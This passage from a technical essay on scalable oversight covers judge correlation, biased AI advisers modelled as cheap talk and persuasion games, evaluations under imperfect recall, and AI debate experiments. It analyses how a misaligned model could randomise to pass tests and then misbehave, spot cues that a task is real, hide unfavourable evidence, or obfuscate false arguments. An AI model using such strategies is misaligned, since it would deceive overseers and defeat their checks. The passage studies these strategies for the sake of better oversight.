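n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten model judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of judges is worth more than five. Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2.

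The theorem about mutual information holds however the two signals are related, so a source cannot gain by garbling its signal even when the two share errors. But shared errors mean that the overseer can no longer treat a high payment as a sign of accuracy. Suppose the overseer compares two candidates with a reference model that is right 90% of the time. One candidate is also right 90% of the time, with independent errors, and agrees with the reference in 82% of cases. The other is right only 80% of the time but makes all of the reference model's mistakes, so it agrees in 90% of cases and earns more. Shared errors weaken the Bayesian truth serum more, because its guarantee of honesty assumes independent evidence.

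Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the effect of correlation from that of ordinary inaccuracy. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both error rates at 10%, the rate of false agreement is 1% if the errors are independent and 4.2% if their correlation, ρ, is 0.36. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces the rate to 3.3%, while halving both error rates and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces it to 2%. The researchers found a similar pattern when they applied probes to 15 open-weight models. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the rate of false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

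Agreement between models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a strong model produced 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and other models' agreement was the best available way to choose among them on every benchmark that was not already close to solved. It also outperformed verifiers trained for this purpose. The paper attributes the result to the models making sufficiently different errors. An overseer would have to check whether this is true on problems with known answers before relying on agreement elsewhere.

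An overseer who knows none of the answers can still prove that some shared errors exist. Gorbett and colleagues ask models about pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, because one of the claims must be false. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they both accept the true claim too. The overseer can be sure of those 6 shared errors. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model rejects the true claim. If both reject it, the overseer can't distinguish their answers from those of two models that are both right. The paper proves that counting the pairs in which both models accept both claims gives the highest lower bound on shared error that anyone can establish from these answers without labels.

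Training a model to be consistent weakens this check. A model that never accepts both claims never visibly contradicts itself, so the lower bound falls to zero even if the model is often wrong. Searching for coherent labels has the same drawback, because it removes contradictions whether or not it removes the errors behind them. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on models' internal activity to find false claims that two models both accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

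## An adviser whose aims differ from the overseer's

Peer prediction gives models a reason to be honest, but only if the overseer has several sources and controls their rewards. Often an overseer has only one adviser, which may want a different decision than the overseer does. Whatever the adviser says is a garbling of what it knows. When both parties share a payoff, as in the off-switch games, the adviser has little reason to be vague unless something limits communication. An adviser with different aims may choose to be vague, and how vague depends on how far the aims differ, whether the adviser can commit in advance to a rule for what it will report, and whether it can prove what it says.

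### Advice that the overseer cannot check

A message is *cheap talk* if sending it does not in itself make the sender worse off and the receiver cannot verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such messages can convey. Suppose a job needs a share θ of a computing budget. The model observes θ, while the overseer knows only that every share between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The overseer grants a share a and loses (a − θ)². The model loses (a − θ − b)², so its loss is smallest when the job gets θ + b. Both parties know b, the model's *bias*.

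If the overseer believed every report, a model whose job needed 0.40 would report needing 0.40 + b. The overseer would expect this and stop taking reports literally. In equilibrium, where neither party gains by changing its behaviour alone, the model's report shows only which of several intervals contains θ, and the overseer grants the midpoint of that interval.

At a cut-point t between two intervals, the model must be indifferent between them, since otherwise some models near t would name the wrong one. The share it wants, t + b, must therefore be halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower interval has length ℓ and the upper one has length ℓ′, the midpoints average t + (ℓ′ − ℓ)/4, so

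ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each interval is longer than the previous one by 4b, so high reports are vaguer than low ones. If there are N intervals, the first has length

ℓ₁ = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N,

and N intervals are possible only if this is positive. The overseer's expected loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the intervals.

With a bias of 0.05, three intervals are possible, with cut-points at about 0.133 and 0.467. A fourth is impossible because the first interval would then have a length of −0.05. The table compares the possible arrangements.

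| Arrangement | Overseer's expected loss | Model's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two messages, with a cut-point at 0.4 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three messages | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| The model decides | 0.0025 | 0 |
| The overseer learns θ exactly | 0 | 0.0025 |

The model would also be better off if the overseer learned θ, but it cannot make an exact report credible. An equilibrium with no useful advice always exists. If the overseer ignores every message, the model loses nothing by sending random ones, which the overseer is then right to ignore. When the bias is 1/4 or more, this is the only equilibrium.

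An overseer who lets the model decide loses only b², where b is the model's bias. This is less than the loss from the best cheap talk whenever informative talk is possible. Delegating also remains better than deciding without advice up to a bias of about 0.29. An overseer who knows that the bias is small should therefore delegate, but one who is mistaken about the bias could lose much more.

An unreliable channel can help both parties. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) gives an example with a bias of 0.1, where the best cheap talk uses two intervals and leaves the overseer with a loss of 0.0308. If a random message replaces the model's one time in 126, three intervals become possible and the loss falls to 0.0300. An overseer who receives a low report allows for the chance of an error and grants slightly more than the report alone would justify. That amount is closer to the model's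 aim, so the model has less incentive to exaggerate.

### An adviser that commits to a rule

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the adviser chooses an information structure before anyone learns the state, and must then report the result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and initially thinks there is a 30% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts if the evidence raises that chance to at least 50%. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must by law report everything they show.

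An investigation that always found the truth would lead to conviction in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. It therefore implicates

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60%

of defendants, of whom exactly half are guilty. The judge convicts all of them, despite knowing that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to secure convictions.

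The judge updates correctly. Multiplying the probability of a result by the posterior after it gives the probability that the result occurs *and* the defendant is guilty. Summing over all results gives the total probability of guilt, so the posteriors must average to the prior. Here they are 50% with probability 0.6 and 0% with probability 0.4, which average to 30%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule imposes no other restriction. The prosecutor can therefore choose any set of posteriors that averages to 30%, and the prosecutor's best choice puts as many defendants as possible exactly at the judge's threshold.

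The judge gains nothing from this investigation. Acquitting everyone would be right 70% of the time, and so are the judge's decisions with the investigation, which correctly convict 30% of defendants and correctly acquit 40%. After an unfavourable result the posterior is 50%, so convicting is no better for the judge than acquitting. After the other result the judge acquits, as they would have without the investigation. The same evidence would help a judge with a threshold of 40%, who would strictly prefer to convict after an unfavourable result.

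A judge who could commit to a stricter standard would do much better. If the judge convicted only when guilt was at least 90% likely, the prosecutor's best investigation would implicate 1 in 21 innocent defendants, and the judge would be right 96.7% of the time. But keeping to this standard would mean acquitting even a defendant who was 80% likely to be guilty, and that verdict would usually be wrong.

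The prosecutor also relies on commitment. If the prosecutor could say anything after seeing the evidence, they would call every defendant guilty, and the judge would ignore them and acquit everyone.

### Evidence that can be withheld but not forged

A model can sometimes prove its claims. For example, it can show that a program crashes by providing an input that crashes it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces the study of such evidence to 1981 papers by Grossman and by Milgrom, in which advisers can stay silent but cannot lie. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers assume that any information a salesman withholds about a product is unfavourable.

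This assumption can force an adviser to disclose all its evidence. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the others have an average of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would rather reveal theirs too. The average of the silent students then falls to 2.45, and more of them reveal their grades. This process, known as *unravelling*, continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain by revealing a grade.

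Unravelling requires disclosure to be free and the audience to be sceptical. If a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and proving it costs 0.1, sellers with a quality below 0.2 stay silent. If buyers naively assume that silence means average quality, sellers with a quality below 0.5 stay silent even when proof is free.

It also requires the audience to know that the adviser has the evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied why managers withhold forecasts that would affect only their firm's share price. In the model that Smith presents from this work, a manager has no information with probability p and cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can then hide among those who have none. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as before. An informed adviser who wants to appear as good as possible stays silent below a threshold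 T, where revealing T and staying silent lead to the same estimate:

T = [p × 1/2 + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T].

The solution is T = √p/(1 + √p), where p is the chance that the adviser has no evidence and T is the value below which it hides the evidence it has. The adviser is silent with probability √p. If p is 25%, the adviser hides everything below 1/3, and it is hiding bad news in half of the cases where it is silent. Even if p is only 1%, the adviser hides everything below 0.09. It is then silent 10% of the time, and it is hiding evidence in nine out of ten of those cases.

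An overseer can restore unravelling without learning what the evidence shows. If a tamper-proof log records that a model ran a set of tests, the overseer knows that results exist and can treat any missing result as a bad one.

### When the overseer's own knowledge backfires

In the off-switch games, giving the overseer more information never lowered the best payoff the two parties could achieve, but with a biased adviser it can leave both worse off. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example that also applies to the computing budget. Suppose a job needs a share of 0, 1/2 or 1, with equal probability, and the model's payoff is highest when the job gets 1/3 more than it needs.

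If the overseer has no information of its own, the model can credibly reveal whether the job needs anything. When the need is 0, the model's preferred amount is 1/3. An honest report gets it 0, while claiming a need would get it 3/4, which is further from 1/3. The overseer's expected loss is 0.042.

Now suppose the overseer also makes a private estimate that is right 70% of the time. If the job needs nothing and the model claims otherwise, this estimate usually lowers the grant to 1/2. That is close to the model's preferred grant, so lying becomes worthwhile and the overseer can no longer rely on the model's reports. With only its own estimate to use, the overseer has an expected loss of 0.071, much worse than before. The overseer would do better to commit to not making the estimate, which adds nothing to the model's information.

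An overseer's private knowledge is more useful when it can expose a lie. In Ispano and Vida's *Designing Interrogations* (2023), a suspect knows roughly how strong the investigator's evidence is likely to be, but not what it is. The investigator does best by holding a back-and-forth interview, revealing some of the evidence and sometimes forgiving a lie. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) find that better outside information can harm the person being advised when disclosing evidence is a burden to the adviser, but not when concealing or falsifying it is.

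### Tests that look like real tasks

An overseer also knows whether a task is real or a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how much the overseer can gain by hiding this from a model.

The overseer runs N tests and then decides whether to deploy the model on a real task. If the overseer does not deploy it, both parties get 0. The overseer gains G if the model does the real task well and loses 1 if the model does it badly. An aligned model wants to do the task well, while a misaligned one loses 1 by doing it well and gains R by doing it badly. The overseer gives each test to a fresh copy of the model with the same memory, so no copy can tell whether its task is real or how many tests came before. Game theorists call this *imperfect recall*.

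Suppose the overseer deploys only a model that does well on every test. A misaligned model that always does the task badly never gets deployed, and one that always does it well gains nothing it wants from deployment. It therefore does best to randomise. If it does each task well with probability q, its expected payoff is

qᴺ × [(1 − q)R − q],

which is highest when

q = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

The table shows how this plays out when a misaligned model has a little or a lot to gain.

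| Tests | Does each task well (R = 1) | Passes every test (R = 1) | Does each task well (R = 9) | Passes every test (R = 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | Almost never | 88% | 0.2% |

More tests make the misaligned model behave better on each task, but its chance of passing all of them still falls towards zero. The overseer therefore learns which kind of model it has, and any misaligned model that passes them all behaves well some of the time.

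Sometimes the overseer can profit from deploying even a misaligned model. If R = 9 and G = 1, the overseer could require good work on slightly less than 90% of a large number of tests. A misaligned model would meet this standard and then do the real task well almost 90% of the time, earning the overseer about 0.8 on average. But the overseer has to commit to the standard. An overseer who expected to profit from deploying either kind of model would have no reason to reject either, and a model that was sure of deployment would do the task badly. Without commitment, the best the overseer can do is reject all misaligned models, which is still possible with enough tests.

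If the model recognises tests, it can pass them all and then misbehave, so the tests are worthless. An overseer who can't erase the model's memory could keep it unsure whether it is being tested by choosing the number of tests at random. But the tests still add nothing unless the overseer commits to always following the random choice, even when that means deploying the model at a point where a misaligned one would certainly misbehave.

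A model may also pick up clues about whether a task is real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen prove that enough tests will still catch misaligned models if every clue has at least some minimum chance of appearing in each test. The number of tests needed may be very large. Suppose a clue appears in every real task but in only one test in 10,000, and a misaligned model does badly only when it sees the clue. The model would have about a 90% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests, and would then do every real task badly.

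*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of reasoning with a simple safety argument. If a misaligned model misbehaved on a random 1% of tasks, 1,000 tests without misbehaviour would reduce the probability of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The scheme also requires tests that the overseer can make realistic and grade correctly, which is hardest for long and complicated work.

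### Do language models fit these games?

All of these models assume that the adviser has stable aims. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, argue that this assumption doesn't require an AI system to want anything in a human sense. If its choices are coherent, one can describe it as if it were maximising some payoff, which may depend on its instructions. They expect commercial pressure to make AI systems' choices more coherent.

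*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models as advisers in the abstract form of the budget game. The prompt gave each model the state, its bias and both parties' payoffs. The models usually reported the state plus their bias, and did not send vague messages. With a bias of 0.12, for example, they reported a state of 0.40 as 0.52. An overseer who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the state. The table compares the share of the possible information that the messages conveyed with the largest share that cheap talk allows in equilibrium. It leaves out one model that often ignored the required format.

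| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 53% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 91% |
| 0.08 | 22% | 85% |
| 0.12 | 18% | 82% |

Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The four reasoning models often named the correct interval when the prompt told them how many intervals the equilibrium had, but the other four almost never did. None of the models used the intervals without that hint.

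This is weaker evidence of honesty than it seems. The researchers simulated an overseer who had learned from many earlier messages how each model's reports related to the truth. Exaggerating by a constant amount gains nothing against such an overseer, whereas one who took the reports at face value would grant exactly what the model wanted. Being vague only increases the model's loss, so Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that the experiment does not show what models would do if vagueness benefited them. The prompt also supplied the models' aims, so the results may not apply to aims that a model acquired in training.

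The overseer in these games knows the adviser's bias, but overseers of real models rarely do. If the bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.1, an overseer that subtracts the average, 0.05, from such reports still loses 0.0025 on average, and the loss grows with the square of the uncertainty. Bergemann and colleagues study when evaluations can reduce this uncertainty, given that a model can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. If more capable models are less biased, the overseer can offer them more freedom in return for revealing their abilities, and it does as well as if it knew the bias. If more capable models are more biased, they would hide their abilities to get the freedom given to less capable ones, so the overseer can only set one limit for all models. *Friend or Foe* (2025) considers the harder case of an adviser that may be helpful or hostile, where the overseer limits the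 harm by restricting the adviser's information and discretion.

Which game applies depends on whether training acts as a commitment. Hasani Balyani and colleagues treat language models as cheap talkers because a model answers after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a rule that others can verify. But a developer can train a model to follow a rule, and an overseer can check its answers to many questions where the truth is known. This amounts to partial commitment. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* represents partial commitment as a report that follows an announced rule with some probability and that the sender otherwise chooses freely.

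In the prosecutor example, suppose that training makes a model report the truth about guilt with probability x, and otherwise the model always reports guilt. If x is 90%, a report of guilt is right 81% of the time, and a judge who follows the reports reaches the right verdict in 93% of cases. If x is below 4/7 (about 57%), a report of guilt is more likely to be wrong than right, so the judge acquits everyone, as they would without any reports.

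The developer, not the model, chooses the rule. A developer who shares the overseer's aims would train the model to report everything it knows. But a developer who earns money when users buy a product is in the prosecutor's position, and could train a shopping assistant to recommend the product as often as it can without making users stop following its advice.

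## A debate before a judge who knows less than the debaters

A biased adviser can gain by leaving things out, and an overseer who knows less may not notice. A second adviser who wants the opposite decision has a reason to point out what is missing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on this principle. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. Both may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, the overseer can use a model's answers without holding a debate each time.

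The proposal works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others.

### From a long argument to one step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers are below 16. The judge can add, and has time to test one number but not all sixteen. The right answer is 6, but a dishonest debater says 7. The rules require this debater to say how many primes are in each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is wrong. The opponent points to a wrong count, and the debater has to split that half in the same way. This repeats until only one number is left, which the judge can test.

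| Range in dispute | True count | Dishonest claim | How the debater splits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0 to 7, and 3 in 8 to 15 |
| 8 to 15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8 to 11, and 2 in 12 to 15 |
| 12 to 15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12 to 13, and 1 in 14 to 15 |
| 14 to 15 | 0 | 1 | 14 is not prime, and 15 is |

The judge now only has to check whether 15 is prime, and it isn't, because it equals 3 × 5. Each round halves the range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers takes 30 rounds and still ends with a single test. A debater who had given the correct count could have split it correctly every time, leaving the opponent no false count to challenge.

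Complexity theory describes how much this adds to the judge's reach. A judge working alone can solve problems in the class P, where the number of steps grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question. If a model supplies a solution and the judge only checks it, the judge can handle problems in NP. With two opposed debaters, the first wins if it has an opening statement such that, whatever the opponent replies, it has a further statement, and so on, that ends with the judge's approval:

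∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question and H is the judge's verdict. Every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory however long the computation takes, has this form. Irving and colleagues conclude that a judge limited to polynomial time can solve any such problem by watching two perfect debaters. Examples include finding the winner of a game of Go with a limited number of moves, or predicting the result of a deterministic simulation with exponentially many steps.

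Real debaters are not perfect, and the honest one might need exponential time to play its part. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. The rules require the debater to write out its whole argument in a form that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write, even when the model's own computation is short.

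### Evidence that the judge cannot see

The judge in the prime example has the evidence but lacks time. Debate helps much less if the judge lacks evidence that nobody can show them. Suppose only the debaters have seen how a coin landed. If it landed tails, a dishonest debater can say whatever an honest one would have said if it had landed heads, so the judge may hear exactly the same debate in both cases. The debaters can inform the judge only by revealing something they could not have faked.

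Irving and colleagues tested this with pictures of handwritten digits. The debaters saw the whole picture, while the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they chose to reveal. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, which it had to name in advance. Given six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

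Part of this gain comes from the judge choosing between two digits after a debate but among ten without one. On the other hand, the researchers tried all nine wrong digits for each picture and counted the liar as the winner if any of them fooled the judge. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit, the honest debater's result with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The liar succeeded most often by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest debater could not show a gap where an 8 would have had a line.

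A debater may not have to produce evidence, as long as it could. In an informal game, Irving and colleagues had two people argue about whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal only one pixel. If one debater claimed that a certain pixel was green and the other knew it was not, the second could win by revealing it, so leaving the claim unchallenged amounted to admitting it was true.

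An opponent can also discourage an adviser from withholding evidence. In the disclosure model discussed earlier, an adviser could hide bad results because the overseer did not know whether the adviser had any. If an opponent has the same results and benefits from revealing them, the adviser gains nothing by hiding them.

### When two biased advisers reveal everything

In the budget game, one biased adviser could report a single quantity only vaguely. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, shows that two advisers reporting on two or more quantities can usually reveal everything they know without proving any of it, however far their aims are from those of the person they advise.

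Suppose a job needs certain amounts of processor time and memory. One adviser wants the overseer to grant too much processor time, and the other wants it to grant too much memory. The overseer can ask the first adviser only about memory and the second only about processor time. Each adviser then reports on the quantity for which it wants what the overseer wants, so neither has a reason to lie.

This also works when the biases overlap. Suppose the first adviser wants one unit more of each resource than the job needs, and the second wants extra processor time but no extra memory. The overseer asks the first how much processor time the job needs and the second how much it needs of the two resources combined. Because the second adviser's answer fixes the total, the first can only trade memory for processor time, which brings the grant no closer to what it wants. The second can change only the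 memory, where it has no bias, because the first adviser's answer fixes the processor time.

Battaglini's result requires the overseer to know the direction of each adviser's bias, but not its size. The advisers must report at the same time and without colluding, and the quantities are assumed to have no upper or lower limits. The two biases also can't point in the same direction or in exactly opposite directions. Debaters who argue for opposite answers to a yes-or-no question have exactly opposite biases, so the result does not show that their debate will reveal the truth.

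### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems by changing the rules, but could not fix one they called *obfuscated arguments*. A dishonest debater could often produce a long argument that had to contain a fatal mistake, but the mistake was very hard to locate.

Prime numbers are another example. Suppose a number is the product of two large, secret primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no factor in any of ten ranges, which together cover everything from 2 to its square root. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The opponent knows this but can only guess which one, with a 1 in 10 chance of being right. If the debater then divides each disputed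 range into ten smaller ones, the opponent's chance of guessing correctly three rounds in a row is 1 in 1,000.

The judge could rely on the fast test here, but many questions have no such test. On those questions, an opponent might be sure that an argument is wrong but unable to show it. If the judge accepted "there must be a mistake somewhere" as a refutation, sound arguments would lose too. The PSPACE theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the debaters can find any factor they need.

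### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's task. One debater, the *prover*, still divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, gives probabilities for the possible combinations of true and false subclaims, instead of having to pick out a false one. The prover then chooses one subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and divides it further. In the last round, a human judges the remaining subclaim. The prover gains the difference between that judgment and the estimator's probability if it named the right direction, and loses the difference if it didn't. In earlier rounds, the estimator's next set of probabilities replaces the human judgment.

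Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is zero. The prover therefore no longer benefits from hiding a mistake so well that it cannot find the mistake itself.

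The paper proves that for any prover, there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover cannot distinguish from the truth well enough to gain more than a chosen amount. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2³ᵠ if each claim is divided into q subclaims. That term is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten, so the prover must divide each claim into only a few subclaims at a time.

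The method must also let an honest prover win, and to do this it has to exclude some true arguments. The estimator could give slightly low probabilities to many subclaims, which together would make the conclusion look doubtful. The paper therefore requires the argument to be *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most studies do. To overturn this, a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. In a proof that fails if any of its q steps fails, ρ is q.

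The guarantee improves as ρ falls. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so an honest prover who is eventually proved right recovers all earlier losses. After d levels of division, the honest prover's guaranteed share of the largest possible stake is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, or 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and there are five levels. The estimator has to keep a dishonest prover's profit below this share, and the bound on the estimator's computation rises at least 16-fold with each further level. The method therefore takes less work than checking the whole argument only if ρ is much smaller than q. Evidence from many overlapping studies can meet this condition, but a proof in which every step is essential cannot.

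The prover must also know whether each subclaim that might come up is true. A prover whose argument is true but unstable loses because, under the rules, such an argument cannot be distinguished from a false one. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which three new co-authors found and corrected in July 2026.

### Judges who had not read the story

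The early experiments on debate in natural language gave the debaters evidence that the judge lacked. In a typical experiment, the judge sees a question about a short story and two possible answers, but not the story. The debaters also see the story. The judge's information is therefore a garbling of theirs and is also redundant. Debaters may quote the story, and the judge can trust that the quotations are real. Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, where a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge may ask questions.

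In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, compared with 50% for guessing. As the advisers became more skilled, accuracy rose with debate but fell with consultancy. Many consultancy errors happened because the adviser steered the judge away from the relevant passage, which an opponent would have quoted.

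In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate before weaker models and human judges. The model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and the human judges 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Consultancy helped less. The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training, for example by having them write several arguments and keeping the most convincing one. This made the judges more accurate, which supports the idea that it is easier to argue persuasively for a true answer than for a false one.

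Consultancy looks worse in these experiments than it might in practice, because the researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A model free to choose its answer would probably be right more often. In the story experiments, debate could also succeed just by showing the judge the right passage. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic with no hidden text. Debate still beat consultancy with assigned answers, but often did no better than letting the judge answer alone. All these experiments used models that are now several generations old.

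### Three experiments from 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) tested debate when the judge could see everything. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, another copy of that model, chose whether to agree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the strong model defended an answer it had chosen. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers, so a judge gains little by approving everything. The last two columns show how often the judge worked through the problem itself before reaching a correct verdict.

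| Debaters and judge | Task | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (could be chance) | 67–82% | 16–31% |
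| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (could be chance) | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the other two, it was no better, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. Elasky and colleagues suggest testing for both conditions before relying on debate, but they found the pattern in only five pairs. Simpler instructions to the judge also halved the gain in the first pair, to 7.3 points.

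The critic's first statement provided almost all the benefit. Leaving out the later exchanges did not measurably change the scores. In the successful pairs, the judge's score was within three points of the critic's own, so the debate mainly passed on what the critic already knew.

In July 2026, Jiang, Chen and colleagues reported a much worse result for debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They selected 620 difficult exam questions on which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debate condition, each model had to keep defending its original answer. In *disagreement resolution*, the two models instead looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could change its answer. A weaker model then gave the final answer.

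| Who or what chose the answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Coin toss between the two models' answers | 50% |
| Judge after reading both models' separate arguments | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate model of the pair, alone | 64.6% |

The judge was far more accurate after a debate than alone, but no more accurate than if it had picked one of the two answers at random. Disagreement resolution did better, though on average not as well as always following the more accurate model, and an overseer would not necessarily know which model that was. The results differed between the two pairs of models tested. Disagreement resolution reached 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, above the better model's 64.9%, but only 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, below the better model's 64.4%.

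The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions in every test, and the judge studied in detail accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A judge who nearly always accepts a consensus does not protect against two models that agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to find the truth, and note that both methods are vulnerable if the models are not. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

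The October study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a false belief. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. One statement in each pair was true. Judges chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers split the 507 human participants between debate, consultancy and group discussions, and about half of the participants started with a false view of the general topic.

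| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, voting weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (could be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% (could be chance) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Accuracy among people who instead questioned a single adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which was not a reliable change. Among those who read a debate, the most confident were also the most accurate. Counting only judgments with a stated confidence of at least 75 out of 100 raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, so an overseer could act on those judgments and investigate the rest.

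Most of the models in the study's table were more accurate than people both before and after the debate. They probably already knew many of the facts, so they had less to gain from the debate. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false view of the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. The model may have been following its instructions instead of weighing the arguments. But Gemma had no such instructions, and a debate between much stronger models still made it far less accurate.

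### Why the results differ

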